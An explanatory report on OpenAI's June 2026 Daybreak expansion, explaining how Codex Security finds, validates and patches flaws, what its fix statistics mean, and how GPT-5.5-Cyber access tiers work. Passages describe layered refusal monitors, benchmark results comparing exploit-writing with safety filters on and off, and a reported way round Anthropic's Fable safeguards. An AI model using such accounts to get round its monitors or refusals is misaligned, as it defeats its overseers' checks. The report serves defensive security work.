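# OpenAI's June 2026 expansion of Daybreak and wider release of Codex Security

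## What OpenAI released on 22 June 2026

Daybreak is OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. It combines OpenAI's models with a tool that searches code for security flaws, a group of partner firms, and rules on access. OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026 and expanded it on 22 June. It gave software developers an updated plugin for Codex Security, the flaw-finding tool. It gave security professionals it had vetted the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that is better at security work than OpenAI's general models and refuses less of it. Security companies got a partner programme. A further offer, called Patch the Planet, provides free expert help to maintainers of widely used open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse).

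Finding serious software flaws used to be the slow part of security work because it took rare skill and long familiarity with the code. OpenAI said in *Daybreak* (2026), its announcement of the expansion, that AI models have made finding flaws quick, that defenders now know of more flaws than they can repair, and that "the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities". It added that defenders everywhere need such models to find and fix flaws before attackers use them.

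### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose a dental clinic lets patients look up their appointments on its website. One patient's appointment has a web address ending in 1041. She types 1042 instead and sees a stranger's name, phone number and treatment. The code checks that she has logged in, but not that the appointment is hers. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner forbids. Suppose also that the clinic, like thousands of others, got this code from a free open-source booking component.

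First, a researcher or a scanning tool reads the component's code and reports that the ownership check seems to be missing. This report is an unconfirmed finding. If another part of the program makes the check, the finding is a false positive. The search is more efficient if it starts from a threat model, a description of what a system must protect, from whom, and where attackers can enter. The clinic's threat model would list patient records as what to protect, nosy patients and outsiders as the possible attackers, and the public website as the entry point.

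The next step is validation, which means gathering evidence that a finding is real. Testers usually do this by running the code in isolation. For example, they might set up a private copy of the booking system with invented patients, log in as one of them, and request another's appointment. They also check whether the flawed code is reachable, meaning that an attacker's input can get to it in the running program. If only the receptionist's computer can open the faulty page, the flaw exists but a stranger on the internet can't reach it. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real, such as a single request that returns one invented patient's record. A script that runs through every number and copies the whole patient list is an exploit, because it uses the vulnerability to gain something.

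The finder then reports the flaw to the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the component. Reporting it privately, so that they can fix it before anyone publishes it, is called coordinated disclosure. Someone writes a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the vulnerability. Here it might be three lines that check that the visitor owns the appointment. The maintainers review the patch and, if they accept it, merge it into the project. The clinic's patients become safer only when the clinic deploys the patch, so that its website runs the corrected version. A clinic that updates its software twice a year may take months to do this.

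In the week before the announcement, Trail of Bits, a security research firm that worked with OpenAI on the release, privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library that many programs use to send and answer web requests. In one of them, cookies (the small files that a website uses to recognise a visitor) could regain a broader scope after a program saved and reloaded them. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Every program built on aiohttp then still had to update to the new version.

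### From Aardvark to Daybreak

Codex Security is older than Daybreak. OpenAI introduced it in October 2025 as a private beta called Aardvark, The Hacker News (2026) reported. On 6 March 2026, OpenAI renamed it and built it into Codex, its coding agent (a program that reads, writes and runs code on a user's instructions), according to a note later added to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. The March version was a research preview, an early release for testing. It was available to customers on ChatGPT's Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu plans, and was free for the first month.

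OpenAI was meanwhile building Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for deciding who could use its models for sensitive security work. Its general models refuse many requests for such work, because testing a defence often involves the same steps as breaking it. The scheme relaxes some of those refusals for users whose identity and defensive work OpenAI has verified. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations in the scheme on 16 April. The following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI presented an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to US officials. It also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that it could vet them and sign them up.

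Daybreak began on 11 May, the date on OpenAI's own posts introducing the programme, as shown in DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (2026) and Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* gives 12 May.

The May launch grouped existing pieces under one name and offered three grades of model: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and an early GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Hacker News reported that organisations had to request a scan or contact the sales team to get access. In May OpenAI talked mostly about building software securely from the start, and Engadget described finding and fixing flaws as only part of the idea. Six weeks later, OpenAI's main emphasis was on fixing flaws.

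### The four parts of the release

The Codex Security plugin lets developers use Codex to scan a whole codebase or a single recent change for likely vulnerabilities. It reports them with evidence and proposed patches. The June update added more support for handling vulnerabilities after they are found. OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026) lists a workspace for sorting and reviewing findings, exports to other security tools, and a way to check findings from other sources, such as another scanner or a researcher's report, against the current code. A team with a backlog of old tickets could therefore ask Codex which ones still matter. The plugin can also file a confirmed finding in the team's issue tracker once a person has approved the exact text.

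GPT-5.5-Cyber had been available as a preview since May, meant mainly to be more permissive, with fewer needless refusals in specialised work. OpenAI said the June version was also more capable, calling it its strongest model yet for finding vulnerabilities and helping to patch them, and reported higher scores than GPT-5.5's on three security benchmarks. It still recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber for most defenders, and reserved the specialised model for people whose authorised work needed it.

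The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program is for companies that sell security products and services. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) named Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz among the launch partners, along with consultancies such as Accenture. Partners may build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber into what they sell, so their customers benefit from the model's work but cannot use the model directly. This model is the middle grade, and the program did not give partners' customers GPT-5.5-Cyber.

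OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits. The program gives open-source maintainers software and the help of security researchers, whom OpenAI pays. HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports, and the security firm Calif help to sort findings, coordinate disclosure and look for further flaws. More than 30 projects had signed up by 22 June. The first included the programming languages Python and Go, and cURL, a tool for moving data across networks.

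Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what they want, which may be patches, better tests, or help with a backlog of reports. They then check each finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers decide which patches go in and how disclosure happens, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits had already put 25 engineers, about a fifth of its workforce, on a five-day opening sprint, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. The sprint found hundreds of issues and produced dozens of merged patches. Participating projects also get six months of ChatGPT Pro and Codex Security. Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, told WIRED that only about half the time so far had been spent finding bugs, and the rest had been spent adapting AI agents to each project's code and teaching the maintainers to use them.

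### What "wider release" meant

OpenAI widened access to its scanner plugin but kept its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, restricted to vetted users. WIRED wrote that all of the day's announcements belonged to the limited Trusted Access scheme and involved no public release, which is correct for the model but overstated for the plugin.

Codex Security comes in two forms. The cloud scanner, which is the research preview released in March, connects to a team's code on the hosting site GitHub and runs through Codex on the web. The plugin runs inside the Codex desktop app or its command-line version, on a folder the user chooses. The plugin was available at least 19 days before 22 June, though some coverage implied that it first appeared that day. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Security Plugin* (2026), a practitioner's guide dated 3 June, explains how to install it and describes its four functions,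 and OpenAI's announcement refers to "an update".

The five steps in OpenAI's *Get started with the Codex Security plugin* are to install Codex, add the plugin, open a chat, pick a folder and send a ready-made prompt. None of them involves an identity check. OpenAI's documentation page, *Codex Security plugin*, tells users to scan only code that they own or have permission to assess, but it describes no mechanism for enforcing this rule.

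On these pages, OpenAI set no separate fee for the plugin and did not limit it to the more expensive subscriptions. The plugin needs Codex, and in early June OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed some use of Codex in every ChatGPT plan, including the free one. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could therefore probably have run the plugin on 22 June. The table's plugin column is based on that inference, and the table compares it with the narrower access to the cloud scanner.

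| Plan | Price, early June 2026 | Plugin | Cloud scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | No |
| Go | $8 a month | Yes | No |
| Plus | $20 a month | Yes | No |
| Pro | From $100 a month | Yes | Yes |
| Business | Pay as you go | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise and Edu | Through OpenAI's sales team | Yes | Yes |
| API key (direct access for programs) | By the amount of text processed | Yes | No |

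A higher price bought more usage. A scan draws on the same allowance as any other work in Codex, Daniel Vaughan noted, and thorough scans of large codebases use a lot of it. A Plus subscriber could send GPT-5.5 between 15 and 80 messages in five hours, depending on the size of the tasks, while the highest Pro tier allowed 300 to 1,600. A free account was enough to try the plugin on a small project but very unlikely to cover a deep scan of a large one. The cloud scanner's free month had ended in April, though OpenAI's cyber tech lead, Fouad Matin, told WIRED in June that the company had been subsidising its use on both open-source and private code.

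Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had moved from preview to full release but that access remained restricted. No plan included the model. To use it, users had to pass OpenAI's verification and accept closer monitoring.

### Governments and rivals in June 2026

On 2 June, 20 days before the release, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered. The order states that it creates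 no power to require a licence for releasing a model.

The order also gave the Treasury and the security agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. Neither deadline had passed by 22 June. OpenAI wrote that it was working with two White House offices to implement the order, and that a federal testing centre was examining GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before deployment.

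On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government acted much more bluntly against OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, with blocks on its advanced cybersecurity abilities, alongside a sister model, Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls, which limit what technology may go to foreigners, to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model. The bar covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

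The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute. If it is accurate, the request that concerned the government was close to what Codex Security is designed to do. OpenAI had discussed its own announcements with the same government before making them.

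Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department let Anthropic partly restore Mythos 5 a few days before the end of June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI's release fell in the middle of this interruption, which lasted nearly three weeks. SiliconANGLE observed that the interruption left OpenAI room to press its case. Trail of Bits' sprint and the partner agreements must have taken some preparation, so the interruption alone does not explain the release date. The government soon asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

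On the day of the release, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They predicted that the most advanced models would exceed what industry expects and transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The signatories, who included the leaders of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, addressed company boards more than engineers. They asked for faster patching because, they said, AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They also asked firms to take needless systems offline, replace software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse for breaches. They said none of this advice was new. They recommended AI tools for defence but did not name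 OpenAI or any product.

By then, several of the same governments were dealing directly with OpenAI. In the month before the release, the company had made Trusted Access for Cyber agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI described its relationship with Britain more loosely, as a "growing and trusted partnership" that also covers testing. By 8 July, OpenAI had added Poland and the Netherlands to the list in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). New Zealand, whose agency signed the Five Eyes warning, appears in neither version.

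In Europe these agreements also gave OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI had launched a cyber action plan for the EU in early May and offered the European Commission access to a new model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Mythos and had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

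## How Codex Security finds, checks and patches a flaw

Codex Security uses a language model to read a program's code, run parts of it and propose fixes. The plugin and the cloud scanner work nearly the same way. According to OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, a plugin scan builds a threat model, searches for possible flaws, validates them, works out how an attacker could use them, and writes a report. Patching is a separate job that normally begins after a person accepts a finding.

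An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A coffee wholesaler lets cafés read their invoices on its website, and the invoice page has the same kind of flaw as the clinic's appointment page. A café owner who changes the 5012 at the end of her invoice's web address to 5013 sees what the café across the street pays for its beans. The faulty code is four lines long:

```
@login_required
def show_invoice(request, number):
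    invoice = invoices.find(number=number)
    return page(invoice)
```

The first line blocks visitors who have not logged in. The third fetches the invoice whose number is in the web address. No line checks that the invoice belongs to the café asking for it.

### Building the threat model

Codex starts with the code and anything the team has written about it. In the cloud version, according to OpenAI's *FAQ*, the model summarises how the program fits together and where outsiders can reach it, classifies the project, and merges these notes into one overview. The team can edit the overview, and OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends that it name the entry points, the assumptions about who may do what, the sensitive data, and the areas to review first. The wholesaler's overview might read: "Cafés log in to a public website to read invoices. A café may see only its own. Our bookkeepers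 may see all of them. Review the invoice and payment pages first."

The sentence about cafés seeing only their own invoices matters most, and the tool could easily get it wrong. Nothing in the four lines of code shows that invoices are private. The model can infer it because invoices usually are, but some businesses deliberately let any customer open a shared document. If the draft described invoices as open to every logged-in café, the rest of the scan would probably miss the flaw. OpenAI tells users to edit the threat model first whenever findings miss the areas they care about or turn up in unexpected places.

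### Searching the code

Codex uses the threat model to look for missing or broken controls, such as the absent ownership check, and for paths an attacker's input can take from where it enters the program to where it does harm. The search produces a list of candidate flaws, one of which would be that `show_invoice` gives any invoice to any logged-in café.

The plugin reads the current code. The cloud scanner works through commits (saved sets of changes), from the newest back as far as the user chooses, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*. The first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large codebase.

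The main danger at this stage is that the model misses a flaw, since it may overlook on one reading what it would notice on another. A deep scan reduces this risk by repeating the search with several agents until further runs find nothing new. According to OpenAI's instructions for its command-line tool, which appear in Socket's *@openai/codex-security*, a deep scan in August 2026 used four search agents at a time by default and could search for up to 96 hours. Each report also lists the areas that the scan put off. If these include the invoice pages, a short list of findings is little evidence that the code is safe.

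### Validation

Codex next tries to show that each candidate is real. The cloud scanner copies the code into a container, a sealed-off environment that it deletes afterwards. It may build the program there, run tests, and save the output as evidence. For the invoice page, it could create accounts for two imaginary cafés, log in to one and request the other's invoice. If the page shows the second café's prices, Codex marks the finding as validated, and that request is the proof of concept.

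Often the program won't start in the container. The wholesaler's site, for example, may need a customer database or a payment service password that the container lacks. The test then fails for a reason unrelated to the flaw, and Codex leaves the finding unvalidated and logs what it tried. A reviewer who takes "unvalidated" to mean "disproved" could dismiss a real vulnerability. Codex could also validate a flaw that can't be exploited on the live site, if the test copy has a protection switched off that the live site has on.

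The isolation is weaker on a user's own computer. The command-line tool runs with the user's permissions and can read the machine's files by default. The programs it starts can inherit passwords and access keys for unrelated services. OpenAI therefore tells users to scan only code they trust and to start a scan with only the credentials it needs.

### Judging the attack path

A validated flaw may still be hard to exploit, so Codex also assesses whether it is reachable, what an attacker would gain, and how severe it is. The plugin does this after validation, although it has already followed some of the same routes through the code during its search. Any café with an account can reach the invoice page and carry out the attack by changing one digit. The flaw exposes names, addresses and prices but doesn't let anyone alter or delete them. A sensible severity rating would be high, though perhaps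 not critical.

Errors here tend to come from facts that are not in the code. If the wholesaler's network lets only warehouse computers open the website, few strangers could use the flaw, but that setting may be stored on network equipment that Codex never examines. The report should give the evidence for and against each finding, and a person then decides whether to accept it.

### Patching, verifying and handing over

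For an accepted finding, Codex writes the smallest change that should remove the flaw. It adds a regression test, which will fail if the flaw ever comes back. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* has the plugin save the patch as a separate file, so that the code stays as it was until someone has read the change and applied it. On the invoice page the patch could alter one line:

```
    invoice = invoices.find(number=number, customer=request.customer)
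```

The database now returns an invoice only if both the number and the café match. The owner who types 5013 gets an error page.

This patch has two defects. The wholesaler's bookkeepers belong to no café, so the patch locks them out of every invoice. It also doesn't fix a second address, where the site offers each invoice as a PDF and also lacks a check. Codex's verification step is meant to catch both kinds of mistake. It repeats the original attack, runs the new test and the project's relevant existing tests, checks that legitimate users can still do their work, and tries similar ways around the fix. It can test the bookkeepers' access only if it has information about them, which is another reason to get the threat model right.

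After the patch passes verification, a person still has to read the results, including anything Codex could not test, and record a reason for closing the finding. In the cloud version, the reviewer can turn the patch into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues inspect before merging. The wholesaler's engineers, not Codex Security, merge the patch and then deploy the new version to the website.

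### The same page under a rule-based scanner

Conventional code scanners check code against written rules without running it, a method called static application security testing (SAST). One common rule flags text typed by a visitor if it reaches a database command unchecked. On the invoice page, the scanner would trace the number from the web address to the database, find that the database software handles it safely, and report nothing. Another common rule flags private pages that have no login check, but this page has a login check. The code breaks a rule of the wholesaler's business, which no general set of rules contains.

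The wholesaler could add its own rule that any code fetching an invoice must also name the customer. The scanner would then flag this page and the PDF page quickly, and give the same answer every time. But someone has to think of the rule first. Codex can work out from the word "invoice" and the threat model that something is missing, though it costs more to run and may miss on one run what it found on another. OpenAI recommends using both. Its help article, *Codex Security*, adds that the tool does not rely on fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks).

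### What the June update added

OpenAI's 22 June announcement listed scans of whole codebases and of recent changes among the plugin's abilities, but neither was new. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, from when deep scans still had to cover a whole codebase, already explains how to scan a codebase, run a deep scan, check a single change and fix one finding. For scanning, the update only let users run deep scans on a single folder, run standard scans on code with no saved history, and resume interrupted scans.

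Scanning a single change is quicker because Codex reads only that change and the code that directly supports it, according to OpenAI's *Scan code changes for security*. If the wholesaler's engineer had run this kind of scan before merging the invoice page, it might have caught the flaw. A scan of next month's delivery calendar redesign would probably miss that flaw.

The largest addition was triage, the sorting of findings that a team already has. These may come from another scanner, a ticket system or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Codex treats each report as an unproven claim and compares it with the current code, without running anything. It then gives one of the three verdicts that OpenAI defines in *Triage a backlog*. The wholesaler's old reports might come out like this:

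| Verdict | Report | What the code shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A researcher says one café can open another's invoices | The page never checks who owns the invoice |
| Not actionable | A scanner warned two years ago about the search box | The team has since removed the search box |
| Needs review | A tester says password-reset links never expire | The time limit is set on the server, outside the codebase |

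A report is "confirmed" if reading the code supports its claim. A team that wants evidence from the running program has to request validation separately. Codex ranks confirmed reports by how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, and ranks uncertain ones in a separate queue. It keeps a separate result for each report, even if five researchers report the same invoice flaw, so the team has to merge duplicates itself.

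OpenAI also promised to "automate patch generation at scale" for backlogs. In practice, the plugin takes approved findings one at a time, as OpenAI describes in *Remediate a vulnerability backlog*. OpenAI also warns elsewhere against asking Codex to fix every finding from a scan in a single task. A one-line change to the invoice page is much easier to review on its own than in a patch with 40 other repairs. The bulk feature saves the time spent writing patches, but most of the review time remains.

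The update added SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, for passing results to other software. A SARIF file lists each finding and its location in the code, and many security tools can read it. Once a team uploads the file to a service such as GitHub, the findings appear beside the affected lines of a proposed change, as Vaughan's *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026) explains. The wholesaler's engineers would see the warning next to `invoices.find`, where their older scanner's warnings already appear.

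OpenAI mentioned CodeQL in the same sentence. CodeQL is a code-analysis tool in which users write queries, much as they would to search a database. *Static Analysis*, a set of instructions for AI agents from Trail of Bits, describes how CodeQL tracks the movement of data through a program. For example, a query could find every page that fetches an invoice without specifying a customer. OpenAI's *Export and track security findings* lists SARIF and two general-purpose export formats, JSON and CSV, but doesn't mention CodeQL. OpenAI probably meant that Codex can write or use CodeQL queries to turn a confirmed flaw into a rule for finding similar ones.

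The plugin also runs from the command line, so a team can add it to continuous integration, the automatic checks that run whenever someone changes the code. There it can scan a change, write and test a patch for each finding, and return the results with a list of anything it could not fix. No person chooses which findings to patch, but the team still reviews the patches as usual before merging them.

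### What "fixed" means in OpenAI's figures

In June OpenAI reported that the cloud scanner had examined over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases since March. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and over 500,000 more had "automatically been determined to be fixed". A graphic in the same announcement shortened this to "500K+ Fixed findings", and some reports said that the tool had automatically fixed them. In OpenAI's wording, "automatically" describes how the findings were determined to be fixed and leaves open who repaired the code. Codex Security cannot merge its own patches.

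OpenAI did not explain how the system decides that a finding is fixed. The closest description is of the later command-line tool, which can compare two scans of the same code. It matches findings with the same root cause and labels each one new, persisting, reopened, resolved or unknown. A finding missing from the later scan does not count as resolved if that scan was incomplete or did not cover the same area.

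Suppose the cloud scanner works in a similar way, and the invoice finding appears in May but not in June. The wholesaler may have merged Codex's patch, an engineer may have fixed the page without reading the report, or the company may have scrapped online invoices. The June scan may also have missed the flaw. A different finding may have disappeared because it was a false positive. A comparison of scans could count the finding as resolved in each of these cases. The 500,000 would then be findings that stopped appearing, and an unknown share of them would be vulnerabilities that someone had fixed with Codex's help.

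The 70,000 are stronger evidence because they rest on human judgement, but a finding marked as fixed may not yet be fixed in the deployed code. Glama's *Codex Security Cloud MCP* lists the functions of an outside developer's connector to the cloud scanner, which lets a user close a finding as fixed, won't fix, duplicate or false positive. The connector can also apply a patch to the user's local copy of the code and immediately close the finding as fixed, before anyone has merged or deployed the change. In *Defense Factory*, OpenAI charted the urgent findings that its own staff had completed, and cautioned that a completed record does not show that anyone independently verified the deployed fix.

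OpenAI did not publish the total number of findings, which is the most important missing figure. If the scanner reported 600,000, nearly all are gone, but if it reported five million, most are still open or were wrong. OpenAI also left out how many findings it had validated, how severe they were, how many were dismissed by users as false positives, and how many fixes used a patch from Codex.

In March, OpenAI reported that the scanner's trial had produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from 1.2 million commits in 30 days. At the same rate, 30 million commits would yield about 284,000 findings of those two grades. So unless the rate rose sharply after March, a large part of the 500,000 must have been less serious. This estimate is rough, and the codebases in the trial may have been unusual.

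OpenAI has published more useful numbers for Patch the Planet. A later version of its Daybreak page lists 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. There were about a third as many patches as issues, and maintainers accepted about seven in ten patches. These ratios can't be calculated from the cloud scanner's figures.

### How often the findings are wrong

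In its March announcement, OpenAI reported three improvements during the trial. The false positive rate had fallen by more than 50% across all codebases, and the share of findings with an exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%. In one case, repeated scans of the same code produced 84% less noise, meaning reports not worth a team's time. All three figures are relative, so a team deciding whether to use the tool can't tell from them whether the false positive rate fell from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%, a difference that would matter a great deal to its decision.

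According to the same announcement, Codex Security's findings had led to 14 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Other researchers had also reported two of them. The entries included several memory errors in GnuTLS, a library that encrypts internet connections. These discoveries show that the tool can find serious flaws in widely used software, but not how many false reports OpenAI's researchers had to discard.

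Later in 2026, OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reported an absolute false positive rate of 0.81% from the company's own systems after dynamic validation, which tests a finding against running code. Only 19.5% of findings had reproduced in such tests, or about 195 of every 1,000. If the 0.81% refers to those 195, only one or two of them were false. The other 805 would be a mix of mistakes and real flaws that the test environment could not reproduce, and OpenAI did not publish the split.

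The 0.81% therefore describes findings that had already passed a demanding filter, and it shouldn't be expected from a first scan. The pool also included reports from OpenAI's other security tools, and OpenAI's engineers had built special environments for the tests. A small company running the plugin on a laptop has neither the environments nor the staff. Still, the result is a good argument for validation, since a finding that Codex has reproduced deserves far more trust than one it has reached only by reasoning.

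The best outside evidence comes from ENISA and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. In November 2026 they reported on a review that used several AI models and tools, including the Codex Security plugin, to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible issues and confirmed 95% as genuine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

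The high rate is encouraging because it comes from the maintainers, who know the code best. But it combines results from all the models and tools, so it doesn't show how the plugin did alone. OpenAI credits the result to AI combined with human expertise, and if experts removed weak findings before the maintainers saw them, the raw error rate was higher. None of these figures measure how many flaws were missed, so a team whose scan finds nothing has no published rate for judging how much to trust that result.

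### Codex Security in late 2026

OpenAI split the tool into more pieces over the summer. It released the command-line version as open-source software, although *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI* described it as an early release that required access. By August this version could also run on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI also began a research preview of automatic security reviews for pull requests, which *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* described. The cloud scanner was still a research preview in the autumn, but OpenAI had started to charge for it by the amount of text the model processed.

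OpenAI presented two more tools, Daybreak Red Team and Daybreak Defense Factory, on 12 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). Red Team, which is in early access, uses a group of agents to attack a web application with its owner's permission and confirm which weaknesses are real. It can try the attack again once a patch is ready.

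Defense Factory takes findings from Red Team or from a company's existing security tools, traces each one through the code and prepares a patch. Customers with access install it as a preview plugin in ChatGPT and connect it to GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*. The plugin can scan a whole codebase or chosen folders, repeat the scan on a schedule, watch new commits, and review pull requests before they merge.

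OpenAI uses the name "Defense Factory" for a product, for its own internal security operation, and for the general method of running agents continuously to find and fix flaws. On its product page, *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, the Defense Factory product runs remotely, while a "Daybreak Plugin" scans code in Codex and keeps the findings on the user's computer. These look like the successors of the cloud scanner and the Codex Security plugin, respectively, and the picture beside the Defense Factory entry shows Codex Security Cloud.

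At the coffee wholesaler, Defense Factory could check the invoice page as soon as an engineer proposed it and have a patch ready the same day. Engineers would still review, test and merge the patch. Somebody should then check that the live website blocks the wrong café from seeing invoice 5013, because OpenAI's engineers found that merged patches had not always reached all of their running systems. In the published design, automatic retesting of a deployed fix is still only a proposed addition that a customer would have to build.

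## GPT-5.5-Cyber: what it can do and who may use it

The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly reduced how often the model refused requests from security staff. The June version also made it better at carrying them out.

When OpenAI released the preview on 7 May, it wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it did not expect GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to beat GPT‑5.5 on every security test.

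A score of zero can mean that a model refused a task or that it couldn't do it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) separated permissiveness from skill by testing the same model, GPT-5.5, with and without OpenAI's safety filters. It wrote working exploits for 120 of 898 vulnerabilities with the filters off and none with the default filters on. In 88.2% of cases, the default filters stopped it before it had used a single tool.

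### Where the refusals come from

OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly harmful requests and also runs monitors outside them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's abilities and risks, describes how the monitors work. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies which kind of threat, if any, the response might serve, and blocks the response if the risk is high.

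Trusted Access for Cyber relaxes the filters outside the model but leaves in place the caution the model learned in training. In the ExploitGym tests, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even with the filters off. GPT-5.5-Cyber is more permissive because OpenAI also reduced that learned caution.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) later reported figures for the two layers. The company wrote a set of sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Its newer general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with the outside filters on and 2.0% with them off, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. For this kind of work, removing the filters alone made almost no difference, and nearly all of the gap between the models came from training. The figures don't cover routine defensive work, which the general models do far more readily.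 GPT-5.5-Cyber still turned down more than four in ten of the requests OpenAI intended for specialists.

### One request at three levels

Suppose the coffee wholesaler's website uses a component with a published vulnerability. The company's security engineer has installed the patch and wants proof that it works, so she asks for a program that exploits the flaw and runs one harmless command on the live website's server. Sample answers to similar requests in OpenAI's May post suggest what response she would get at each level.

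Ordinary GPT-5.5 would probably block the conversation as a possible security risk, or decline to write the exploit and offer something safer, such as a program that checks which version of the component the company runs.

GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber would write the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable practice server to try it on. It would offer a plan for checking the company's own systems without breaking into them, rather than aim the exploit at the live website.

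GPT-5.5-Cyber would write a tool that tries the exploit on the live address and records what comes back.

In OpenAI's sample, the user typed only a web address and gave no evidence of owning the site, so the request could have come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI therefore has to check beforehand who the user is and what work they may do. Some requests are off limits even to approved users. The May post listed stealing passwords, hiding from detection, keeping secret access to a system, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

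### Who qualifies and what OpenAI monitors

| Level | Who may use it | Checks on the user | Monitoring and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users and developers | No security vetting | Standard filters; review of suspicious accounts |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders, as individuals or organisations | Identity, defensive purpose and account security | Looser filters for authorised defensive work; malicious activity still blocked |
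| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Verified defenders whose authorised work needs it | Stronger verification and a login that resists phishing | Closer monitoring, limits on approved uses, and review |

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power and communications. By June, it described the intended users as people whose authorised tasks, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), ran into refusals at the middle level.

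From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using its most capable and permissive security models to turn on Advanced Account Security, because anyone who stole an account would have its owner's access. Organisations could instead confirm that their company login resists phishing, meaning that a fake login page can't capture what an attacker needs to log in.

In May and June, OpenAI described the stronger verification for GPT-5.5-Cyber only in general terms. In an August post, it gave a little more detail, listing identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions to approved uses, and legal attestations, in which users formally vouch for their work. It also gave individual members until 1 September to adopt hardware security keys, small physical devices needed to log in.

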